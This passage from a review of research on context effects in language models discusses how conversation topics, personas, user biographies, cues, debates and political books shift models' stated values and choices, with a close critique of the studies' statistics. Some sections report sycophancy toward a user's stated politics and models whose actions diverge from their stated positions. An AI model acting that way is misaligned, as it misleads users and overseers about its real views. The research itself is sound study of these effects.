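Ipsative stability allows a fairer comparison because it compares each respondent's values with one another and doesn't depend on the spread between respondents. ChatGPT changed much less by this measure. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.90 for six of the ten pairs of topics, compared with 0.59 for the young adults over eight years.

The measures can give very different results. ChatGPT ranked its values almost identically after the grammar and poem conversations (*r* = 0.90), but its average universalism scores differed by 1.84 standard deviations. Many of the large values of *d* may therefore reflect small shifts that hardly changed the model's priorities.

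The other four pairs had correlations between 0.40 and 0.52, and all four include the joke. A possible reason appears in the paper's transcript, where GPT-4 lost track of its role as the human user and said that, as an AI chatbot, it had no personal needs. After reading this, ChatGPT may have been less likely to say that a person with strong wants was like itself.

The poem wasn't neutral either, since it praised birds, rivers and the waking earth, and universalism includes concern for nature. The 4.33 in the table is for universalism, which was higher after the poem than after the joke. The largest difference between conversations may therefore be partly due to what these two said about needs and nature.

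The paper includes one transcript for each topic. If every run used that transcript, the significance tests show that the shifts hold across answer orders, but not that another conversation about jokes would have the same effect. The researchers also compared the topics only with one another, not with a fresh context, so the results don't show which conversations moved ChatGPT away from its usual answers.

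### Tolkien characters and famous people

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, used the same questionnaire and five topics with 21 models, including Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5. Another copy of the tested model played the user, and the two exchanged three messages after the opening one. The researchers again asked each item separately.

This study tested both assigned personas and default answers. In the persona tests, each model played 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's Middle-earth, such as Gandalf and Sauron, and 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. Rank-order stability has a clear meaning when the characters are distinct. If Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron after a game of chess, he should still be more benevolent after a joke.

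The models were poor at this. The best, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an average correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B had 0.46 for the real people but only 0.24 for the fictional characters. The human figures were 0.57 for children over a two-year period and 0.66 for young adults over an eight-year period.

Kovač and colleagues argue that this comparison favours the models, since famous characters have well-established personalities and a few messages about grammar are a much smaller disturbance than years of growing up. A model that scores below people is therefore less stable than they are, but a model that scores above people isn't necessarily as stable as they are. The argument is reasonable, and it avoids the problem with *d* because it rests on correlations. But the study doesn't report how closely the rankings agree after two different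 conversations on the same topic, so some of the instability may come from variation between conversations in general rather than from the change of topic.

Answers were steadier without a persona. The models' rankings of values then had an average correlation across topics of 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, compared with 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model and 0.17 for its base version. Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base version.

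The topic also affected what the characters chose to do. In one test, the Middle-earth characters decided how many coins to give a beggar. Mixtral again had the highest correlation between the amounts given after different topics, at 0.31. Characters with higher benevolence scores tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral. In an easier test, where the real people decided how much time to devote to religion, the best models reached about 0.67.

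### When the persona wears off

The researchers then lengthened Mixtral's conversations from 3 messages to 43. Its rank-order stability on the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, and almost all of the drop came in the first 35 messages. Its ipsative stability hardly changed.

Kovač and colleagues compared each character's ranking of values with a neutral ranking, which they got from Mixtral with no persona and no conversation. As the conversations grew longer, the characters moved closer to the neutral ranking and so became more alike. Each character's values were therefore in much the same order whatever the topic, but the differences between characters, which determine how they rank against each other, became small and unreliable. The researchers suggest that training the model to be a helpful assistant causes the drift.

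For the models without a persona, ipsative stability also stayed the same in longer conversations. This is some evidence that a long chat doesn't disrupt a model's default priorities, but the test only compares conversations of the same length on different topics. If long conversations shifted the answers in the same direction whatever the topic, the correlation would stay high, as it did for the Mixtral characters.

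### Longer conversations with newer models

All the models in these two studies are several generations old. Two 2026 studies used newer models in longer conversations, but those conversations were related to what the questionnaires measured, so neither study repeats the original test.

*Stable Personas* had seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It also tested the models with no persona. Each model described a typical workday to a partner who asked simple follow-up questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself. GPT 5.1, Claude and Gemini also rated every model's conversation so far, including their own, without seeing the persona instructions. Scores range from 0 to 36.

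| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 → 18 | Observers, turn 6 → 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

The self-reports were steady even without a persona. The table gives averages over seven models, but the changes for individual models were also small, from −0.7 to +1.6 points. The observers' ratings of the high-intensity personas fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

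The persona instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two measures. They remain in the context, so a model can answer the questionnaire from them at turn 18 as easily as at turn 6. The observers see only the conversation. Their lower ratings may mean that the models were playing the role less strongly, but the study gives other explanations. The conversation may have moved to subjects where the symptoms were less likely to appear, the partner may have been too bland to draw them out, or the observers may have judged longer transcripts differently. Agreement between the observers also fell as the conversations went on.

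These results are compatible with the Mixtral ones because the two studies measured different things. The ADHD study shows that the average scores of widely separated groups remained stable. It doesn't test whether a model can keep 60 characters in the right order, and a single symptom score can't show whether a respondent's values stay in the same order.

Only the row without a persona describes default answers. In that row, the models' self-reported ADHD scores were moderate, but observers saw almost no symptoms, which is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

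*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* tested only assigned personas in its longer conversations. Five models played patients from published case reports and answered nine neutral questions about situations involving food. They completed the eating disorder questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. Between the first and last questionnaires, four models' overall scores rose by amounts the researchers called clinically small, ranging from 0.08 points for DeepSeek to 0.22 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT OSS's score fell by 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant.

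Most of the increase was in the items about restricting food, which rose by 0.21 to 0.74 points. Scores for concern about weight and body shape were already close to the maximum, so they could not rise much. An average over the whole questionnaire may therefore understate how much the conversation affected the answers that had room to rise.

The patients became more extreme over the dialogue, whereas Mixtral's characters moved towards a neutral profile. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference. Each question about food led the model to write more about its eating problems, and by the last questionnaire its context contained nine such accounts. A conversation about chess or grammar gives Gandalf little chance to express his values. Neither study varied the subject and the persona together, so this remains a guess. The longer dialogues also had no condition without a persona,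 so we can't tell whether talking about food would raise a model's default scores.

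## Short cues and unrelated work before a choice

When a model must choose between two options, a small change in its preference usually doesn't change which one it picks, but it can if the options were nearly tied. The choices a researcher offers therefore partly determine whether earlier text seems to matter.

### The red shirt

In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a one-sentence cue. The models read that a friend had arrived at a fruit market in his favourite bright red shirt, and had to say whether he was most likely to buy a banana, an apple, a pear or grapes. They favoured the apple, and the researchers recorded a priming effect for all six models.

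To check that the shirt was responsible, they calculated how much each word contributed to the probability of the apple. They used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that removes words in every combination and averages the change in probability when each word is put back. Suppose the probability is 0.40 without "bright" or "red", 0.45 with only "bright", 0.80 with only "red" and 0.85 with both. Adding "red" raises the probability by 0.40 in either case, so its Shapley value is 0.40. In the experiment, the words "bright red" contributed strongly to the choice of the apple.

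So the colour probably affected the answer, but perhaps not through priming. The prompt says the shirt is the friend's favourite, which is weak evidence that he likes red things, so the model may have used the colour as relevant information. The question also asks what the friend will buy, so the answer is a prediction about him, not the model's own preference.

A better test would describe a passer-by wearing the shirt and ask the model which fruit it would choose itself. It would also include versions with a yellow shirt and with no shirt. Shaikh and colleagues report only one prompt. They couldn't get the probabilities for Claude, Gemini and Mistral, so they judged the effect on those models from the answers alone.

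Better evidence of priming in the strict sense exists for words. In *repetition priming*, seeing a word once makes it easier to process the next time. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured this in seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones. Three earlier exposures to a word produced an effect of 2.11 to 4.12 on the study's scale in the base models, but only 0.61 to 1.85 in the instruction-tuned ones. The effect also faded with distance in most of the instruction-tuned models, but not in the base models. If preferences behave the same way, which nobody has shown, chat models should be harder to prime than the base models they come from.

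### The same record for a person and a machine

Researchers can test whether a model uses earlier text as information by keeping the text the same and changing whom it describes. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with a trust game in *Social Priors*. The model has $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player may return part of it. Before choosing, the model saw a record of ten past exchanges with either generous or meagre returns. In some runs the other player decided the returns, and in others a random device did.

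The players were two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. Kumar and colleagues had trained one on documents that describe AI users as mostly helping others, and the other on documents that describe them as mostly exploiting others.

| Average amount sent | Person, generous record | Person, exploitative record | Device, generous record | Device, exploitative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpful users | $8.60 | $4.30 | $8.90 | $5.40 |
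| Trained on exploitative users | $7.30 | $0.08 | $9.00 | $7.20 |

The model trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to the person and most of its money to the device. If the low returns in the record had merely primed it to choose a low number, it should have sent similar amounts to both, so it must have taken into account who was responsible for the returns. The other model distinguished between the person and the device much less, so it is harder to rule out that the numbers influenced it directly.

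Learning from the record can't explain everything either, because more evidence of exploitation shouldn't make a player more generous. After three exploitative exchanges, both models sent the person nothing, but after ten, the model trained on helpful users sent $4.30. Both models were specially trained, so the amounts are weak evidence of how an ordinary chat model would play.

### A liberal user and a conservative user

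In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part of the study, they placed a short biography of the user before an unchanged question from a national election survey. In one example, the user is a Black man in his forties with a secondary education who calls himself liberal in one version and conservative in the other. The question is whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel.

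The researchers combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 biographies. Eight of the ten models gave enough usable answers. The table shows how far these models' average answers shifted on a five-point scale, compared with their answers to a user described as ideologically neutral. Positive numbers are shifts towards the side the study associates with liberals.

| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user |
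|---|---|---|
| Command A | −0.24 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.63 | +0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.57 | +0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.61 | +0.51 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | +0.71 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.60 | +0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.16 | +0.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.17 | +0.51 |

Every model's answers moved towards the user's stated ideology, and six of the eight models moved further for a liberal than for a conservative. The gap between a model's answers to the two users ranged from about 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.5 for Qwen. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects, and none shifted any model's answers by more than 0.28 points from those given to the study's reference user, a 40-year-old white man with a secondary education.

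Each model gave around 300,000 answers, but these were not independent, because the same questions and biographies recurred throughout. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with a method that accounts for this repetition. All 16 ideology effects in the table remained statistically significant, as did the effects of gender. Of the 176 effects they tested across all five characteristics, 28 were no longer significant, and 18 of those concerned race.

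### When the premise is part of the question

The same study tested politically loaded premises. Opposing premises produced gaps of 0.34 to 1.26 points in multiple-choice answers and 0.70 to 2.21 points in open answers. All 20 effects, one for each model and format, were significant in the main analysis. All but two, the multiple-choice effects for Command A and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, remained significant in a stricter test that allowed answers on the same topic to be related.

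These gaps are much weaker evidence than the biography results, because the premise did not come before an unchanged question. In the multiple-choice version, the premise was the statement being rated. Models rated their agreement with claims associated with one political side, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and claims associated with the other, such as that immigration depresses wages. The researchers reversed the scores for the second group so that a high score always meant the same political side.

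Write p for the average agreement with the first set of statements and a for the average agreement with the second. On a five-point scale, the reversed score is 6 − a, so the reported gap is

p − (6 − a) = p + a − 6.

A model with a firm political view that rates one set of statements 5 and the other 1 has a gap of zero. A model that rates every statement 4 has a gap of 2. The seven models with public parameters averaged 4.29 and 2.47 on the two sets, which gives the reported gap of 0.76. The gap measures how readily a model agrees with statements from both sides. A model could do so because it tends to agree with any statement, or because it sincerely believes that immigrants pay a lot of tax and also lower wages. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can't establish a change in a policy preference.

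In the open version, the question took the premise for granted, for example by asking how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. The models answered in up to 50 words, and three of the ten also scored the political stance of each answer. A model that does as asked will explain how wages fall, and the judges will score its answer as leaning toward the premise. That slant matters to readers, but it doesn't show that the model would now choose a different immigration policy.

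### Priming or agreement with the user

The question after the biographies stayed the same, but it isn't clear why the biographies changed the models' answers. The word "liberal" may have primed liberal ideas, or the models may have shown *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

If priming explains the effect, the word "liberal" should have a similar effect whether users say that they are liberal, that a neighbour is, or that they can't stand liberals. If the model is agreeing with the user, the neighbour's politics should make little difference, and a dislike of liberals should push the answer the other way. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test such versions, but they cite a 2026 study by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel in which scores on a political test shifted with the stated identity of the person asking, though the questions stayed the same. That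 result fits agreement, but a stated identity can also act as a prime.

The small effects of race and gender don't settle whether models are being primed or are agreeing with the user. They could count against priming, since these details might evoke political associations without stating a view. But the details are also poor evidence of what a user believes, so a model that tends to agree with users would have little basis for changing its answer.

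The model may also have treated the biographies as a role to play. They are in the first person and come directly before a question that begins with "Do you favor", much like the prompts researchers use to make a model imitate a survey respondent. If the model answered as the person in the biography, its answer is a prediction about a liberal man in his forties, just as the apple was a prediction about the friend. Adding a sentence to say that the biography describes the user and that the model should answer for itself would help rule this out.

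An opinion in the prompt can also change a model's answer without making the model agree with it. Shaikh and colleagues asked models how many times the letter r appears in "barrier", and the models wrongly answered 2. When the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave the correct answer, 3. The researchers suggest that the disagreement led the models to check. But 3 is also closer to the friend's number, so this one example can't rule out that the opinion partly swayed the models. If the user also gives an argument for the opinion, the model has a reason to change its answer, and the change is then persuasion.

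### Turning choices into a scale

A single choice reveals little about how strongly a model prefers the option it picked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated the strength of preferences by asking 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In most of the experiments, they asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders, and the model answered only "A" or "B". They sampled each choice independently, so a model's earlier choices couldn't affect its later ones.

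They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model prefers an outcome relative to the others. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal averages give a probability of 50%. If x leads by one unit and the denominator is 1, the probability is 84%.

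The fitted numbers are useful only if the choices are reasonably coherent. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak has no consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models.

### Fixing code before choosing

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether unrelated work changes these preferences. Each prompt began with material from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. It contained a bug report, part of the program and the model's proposed fix, followed by a choice such as whether to save an AI model from deletion or a child from a terminal illness. Among the tests that used choices, this is the closest to the one that put chess and grammar conversations before the values questionnaire.

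They report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after the software work correlated highly with those from direct questions. They also tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes while revealing the software material in ten steps. For GPT-4o mini, the trends had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift.

Whether that is minimal depends on the units of the slopes. The utilities run from about −3 to 3. If the slopes are per step, the steepest trend adds up to roughly 0.6 over the nine intervals, a tenth of the range. That would matter little when two outcomes have very different utilities, but it could reverse a choice between outcomes with similar ones.

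Like the matched pairs of personality statements, these choices can't reveal a change that affects every option equally, which a rating scale could show. This may partly explain why conversation topics shifted ChatGPT's average scores on the values questionnaire, while software work seemed to have so little effect here. The difference could also come from the two experiments using different models and different kinds of text.

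A short instruction can have a much larger effect than pages of code. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model, in one sentence, that it was a particular politician before it made the choices. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, while its utilities as Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a close political ally, correlated at 0.98. So what the earlier text says, and especially whether it assigns a role, seems to matter more than its length.

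### Stable rankings and close choices

A model's choices can change even when the correlation between its old and new utilities is near 1. Suppose six outcomes have utilities of −3, −1, 0, 0.2, 2 and 3, and an earlier conversation changes the middle two to 0.3 and 0. This reverses the model's preference between those two, but the correlation between the old and new lists is 0.997 because the extreme utilities, which affect it most, haven't changed.

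The formula shows why a small shift in utility leaves the model's usual answer to most choices unchanged. With a denominator of 1, if x leads y by 3 units and earlier text lowers the utility of x by 0.6, the model's probability of choosing x falls from 99.9% to 99.2%. If x leads by only 0.2, the same shift lowers the probability from 58% to 34%, so the model usually chooses y instead.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred $10,000 to a car, and a car to $1,000, whichever option came first. When the alternative to the car was $3,000, it chose whichever option was labelled A. They found the same pattern in other close choices, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B, and they interpret it as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities estimated from the averaged answers predict the model's other choices better.

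The better predictions show that the letter determines the answer mainly when the preference is weak. The model may be using the letter to communicate indifference, but a slight habit of choosing A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the preference was too weak to do so. In either case, these are the choices that earlier text is most likely to affect. If a conversation already contains a long run of B's, copying them might outweigh the habit.

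Averaging can also make an unresponsive model look moderate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They averaged over different option orders, which puts a model that always picks the first option exactly in the centre. They warn that a score near the centre may reflect random or mechanical answering rather than moderate views. In a separate test, the models wrote freely before choosing an option, and this systematically changed their positions, so what a model has just written about an item can affect its choice.

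### Choosing what to do next

In the tests above, models chose between descriptions of outcomes. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models act on their choices. They wanted to know whether what a model says it likes matches what it does, because this might help measure the welfare of AI systems, if they can have any.

The researchers first asked several Anthropic models what they would most like to talk about, using three differently worded questions and 100 separate calls for each question. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters on one theme. The themes were the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could move between them and read letters. In some conditions, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the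 choices.

Tagliabue and Dung controlled part of the context. They randomly assigned the themes to rooms in each session and shuffled the letters within each room, so a habit of entering room 1 first couldn't favour the same theme every time. The models had also named their favourite topics in separate calls, so they couldn't have chosen the room with their favourite topic just to be consistent with an earlier answer in the conversation.

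But the choices within a session could still affect one another. At each choice, the model's context contained a record of up to 100 earlier actions and the short description of each room that the model had written on the tour. If it had called one room hostile, that description was in its context for every later choice. Shuffling the rooms doesn't remove this influence, because each description stays with its theme wherever the theme is placed. Fifty visits to the coding room in one session are therefore much weaker evidence of a preference for coding than a first visit in each of fifty sessions.

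Stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. In the second experiment, the models answered a questionnaire about wellbeing, including autonomy and purpose in life, after prompts that differed in form but not in meaning. Their answers generally changed with the prompt, although Tagliabue and Dung found some kinds of consistency. They say they are uncertain whether either method measures welfare. To learn how much a model's earlier actions influenced its later choices in the first experiment, they could erase the action record and room descriptions halfway through some sessions, repeat the tour, and see whether the model returned to the same rooms.

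## Discussion and reading before a moral or political question

A debate or a political book may give a model a reason to change its answer about gun control. If the answer changes, the model may have learned something from the text, or the text's tone and outlook may only have carried over into the answer. A change after a game of chess looks like a fault, because the game gives the model no such reason.

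In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes of this kind in six models. They asked each model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again with the activity still in the context.

### Ask, discuss or read, and ask again

The middle stage took one of four forms:

- **Debate.** Two models with opposing answers argued, each trying to convince the other.
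- **Persuasion.** One model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answer with an assigned technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy, or the endorsement of respected people.
- **Reading.** The model received up to 80,000 words of a political book or speech and summarized the parts that best captured its spirit.
- **Research.** The model searched the web for material about one of the same works and wrote a report.

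For debate and persuasion, the researchers paired models from different companies and ran each pair three times on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse). One dilemma is whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers and projections when a backlog has delayed their permits. For reading and research, they used 51 political questions, on subjects from abortion to single-use plastics, and 14 works. They classed seven as conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven as progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital*.

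They recorded two outcomes, a stated answer and an action. For the stated answer, the model gave a reason and then chose between a supporting and an opposing statement. For the action, it said what it would do as the person responsible, or carried out a small task with software tools. In one task, it staffed a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny a traveller without the required documents. A second model judged which side each action supported, counting a denial as support for stricter immigration controls.

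The table gives the percentage of stated answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
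| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Persuasion changed GPT-5's stated answers more often than debate did. Its rate ranged from 60.8% with appeals to values to 72.7% with facts, while Claude's ranged from 15.1% with endorsements to 29.3% with empathy.

For every model, research changed fewer stated answers than reading did. Geng and colleagues note that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright limits, so the model never had a whole book in its context.

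### Longer conversations and longer books

The researchers tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude in conversations of two to ten rounds. Most of the change in the models' stated answers came in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

To test the effect of reading, Geng and colleagues compared extracts of about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four works. The more the models read of the two conservative works, the more of their answers changed. With the two progressive works, an answer usually changed early or not at all. The researchers had picked these four works because they produced visible changes, so the results don't show how a typical book affects answers.

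Conservative works also had more effect overall. These averages come from the study's figures for individual works:

| Model | Answers changed after conservative works | Answers changed after progressive works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% |

The likely reason is that the models started out mostly progressive. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer to only 21.6% of the questions before it read anything, so a progressive book had few conservative answers to change.

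The figures for individual works don't entirely match the main results. GPT-5's figures for stated answers average 10.4%, but the main result is 13.5%. Grok's figures for actions average 32.5%, but the main result is 23.3%. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

### Asking the same question twice

A model can also change its answer when nothing happens between the two questions. If it chooses one of two options with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 2% when p is 0.99, 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A model that chose one side about 85% of the time would change 25% of its answers without any debate, which is roughly the rate at which Claude changed its answers after a debate. Geng and colleagues do not report asking the question twice with nothing in between, so their rates combine the effect of the activity with an unknown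 amount of ordinary variation.

Their statistical tests don't solve this. For reading, they tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, but a share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers pushes it above zero. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, Geng writes that the tests suggest the shifts are "not noise but systematic". The contrast between the two kinds of book is better evidence that the shifts are systematic. Random variation should produce about as many changes after Marx as after Burke, but Claude changed three times as many answers after the conservative works.

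The lowest rates also give a rough idea of how often answers change through ordinary variation. GPT-5 changed only one of its 51 answers after reading Burke, and one after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. It changed 16 after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, which ordinary variation could hardly explain. The evidence that reading had an effect is weaker for Gemini. It changed 13.0% of its answers after reading a work and 9.5% after only researching one, so most of the 13.0% could be ordinary variation.

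The debate figures are harder to judge because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. Suppose GPT-5 would choose A in 90% of attempts at a dilemma, and the other model in 99%. When the two disagree, it is usually because GPT-5 has given its less common answer, B. If the researchers select that dilemma and ask GPT-5 again, it will probably choose A. With these numbers, 83% of GPT-5's answers on the selected dilemmas would change even without a debate. Collecting new first answers after the selection would prevent this bias, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

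Some of the changes look like ones the models would have made without the conversation. GPT-OSS changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its stated answers in the debate and with every persuasion technique. A model that ignored the conversation would produce such steady rates, but so would one that conceded equally often to any opponent. GPT-5's rate was 18 percentage points higher with fact-based persuasion than in open debate, so at least some of its changes probably came from what the other model wrote.

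*AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how a run of earlier yes-or-no verdicts affects a model's next one, includes the missing condition. Its author asked for each verdict ten times with no history. In a pilot at a temperature of 1, the answers matched the majority answer 95.9% of the time, which implies that two answers to the same question would differ in roughly 8% of cases or fewer. The experiment also includes a neutral history, with equal numbers of yes and no verdicts. The equivalent for Geng and colleagues would be a long book with no political leaning.

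### Why a shift rate can miss an effect

Counting changed answers can be misleading even with a background rate. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models about contentious issues with and without arguments in the prompt. They ran each of six neutral wordings 15 times, which gave 90 answers for every issue and set of arguments.

Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. With arguments only in favour of removal, it supported removal every time. Because the earlier answers were evenly split, one of them would differ from a later answer half the time. Two of the earlier answers would also differ from each other half the time, so the shift rate would be the same with or without the arguments. Comparing the proportions in favour of removal, 50% before and 100% after, shows the change.

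Triedman and Shmatikov examined 575 model-issue combinations and found that the model took the same side at least 95% of the time in only 38.6% of them. In the rest, a single answer doesn't reliably show the model's initial position.

### When the model says one thing and does another

In Geng and colleagues' debates, GPT-5 changed its stated answers more often than its actions, while Claude did the opposite. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers but 9.9% of its actions. The researchers see a partial mismatch between beliefs and behaviour. Geng warns in the AIhub article that an agent could say its position hasn't changed while making different choices.

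That may happen, but these rates don't establish it, because each measure has its own baseline. An action can vary for more reasons than a choice between two statements, because the model has to carry out the task and the judge then has to assign the result to one side. In the street artists' dilemma, the model proposed letting the show go ahead with a noise limit, marshals and the power to stop it. The judge counted this as a yes, but might have counted a slightly stricter compromise as a no.

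Gemini's results suggest that this background can be large. Between 18% and 33% of its actions changed, whichever work it had read or researched. Grok's actions depended more on the work. They changed in 59% to 70% of tasks after four of the conservative works, but in no more than 23% after any progressive one. After Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*, 70.3% of Grok's actions changed, but only 27.5% of its stated answers did. This is the study's best evidence that reading can change a model's actions more than its stated answers, though it comes from one model and one work.

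### Did the models learn from what they read?

If the models had learned from the books, the passages about an issue should most affect their answers on that issue. Geng and colleagues tested this with six of the works and ten political questions. They used a program to find the sentences closest in meaning to each question, then gave the model either the text with those sentences blanked out or only those sentences.

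After reading the full conservative works, Grok changed 90% of its answers to these ten questions. Blanking out the 200 most relevant sentences left the figure at 90%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from a work's broad framing, not its information on particular topics.

The other half of the test complicates this conclusion, because the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of Grok's answers, and the top 50 changed 90%. A short extract therefore had nearly the same effect as a book. One explanation for both results is that a conservative book repeats its outlook on almost every page, so a model can pick it up from a few sentences or from the rest of the book. The researchers also tested DeepSeek, but it changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

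The reading task may itself have encouraged the shift. The prompt gave the title of the work and asked for a summary of the parts that captured its spirit, so the model had just restated the author's outlook when it received the political question. It may have answered as the author would, much as a model might answer in the role of a user whose biography it has read. Some of the works also contain little that bears on the questions. *The Prince* doesn't discuss issues like banning TikTok, yet six of GPT-5's 51 answers changed after it read the book. General principles can apply to new cases, but new information is unlikely to explain those six changes.

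### Arguments for one side or both

MILLSTONE tests more directly how models respond to arguments, because its arguments are about the question itself. Triedman and Shmatikov took about 1,000 short, human-written arguments from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s ProCon website, covering 107 issues that ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They gave the models either no arguments or a randomly ordered set that was one-sided, split three to one, or evenly balanced. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more answered questions on the ten issues that the first five disagreed about most.

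The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, but a single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it took the negative side every time. With one argument in favour added, it did so only 6.7% of the time.

A model that weighs reasons might react strongly to the first good counterargument, so a swing of this size isn't necessarily irrational. But the experiment varied the number of arguments and which side they supported, not their quality. A model that followed the most recent or most vivid argument could produce similar results.

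Some changes clearly weren't responses to the content of the arguments. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but its refusals largely disappeared when any were added, even equal numbers for each side. Balanced arguments give a model no obvious reason to drop its neutrality. Llama 3.1 8B moved 12.2 points in favour of a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. Most of the other shifts against the arguments presented were much smaller, and with 90 answers per condition, many could be due to chance.

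Triedman and Shmatikov combine the results into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. The score counts only cases in which the model's most common answer switches sides, and a switch after balanced arguments counts three times as much as a switch after one-sided arguments. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.58, and Grok 3 mini lowest, at 5.67. A model can therefore get a high score partly by switching sides after balanced arguments, which isn't what most people mean by an open mind.

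### When an answer ought to change

Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether open-mindedness is good in a model. They note that an open-minded model can respond to evidence, but that anyone who controls its sources can also manipulate its answers.

Models can have good reason to change their answers after discussion or reading. Geng and colleagues told the models that wrote their dilemmas to avoid an obviously correct answer, so an opponent could easily raise a consideration that the first answer had missed. A model that never changed its answer would be ignoring the discussion. People who give an assistant documents usually want it to use them, and Du, Kümpel and colleagues observe in *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* that a model should sometimes accept a user's stated beliefs and sometimes keep to what it already knows.

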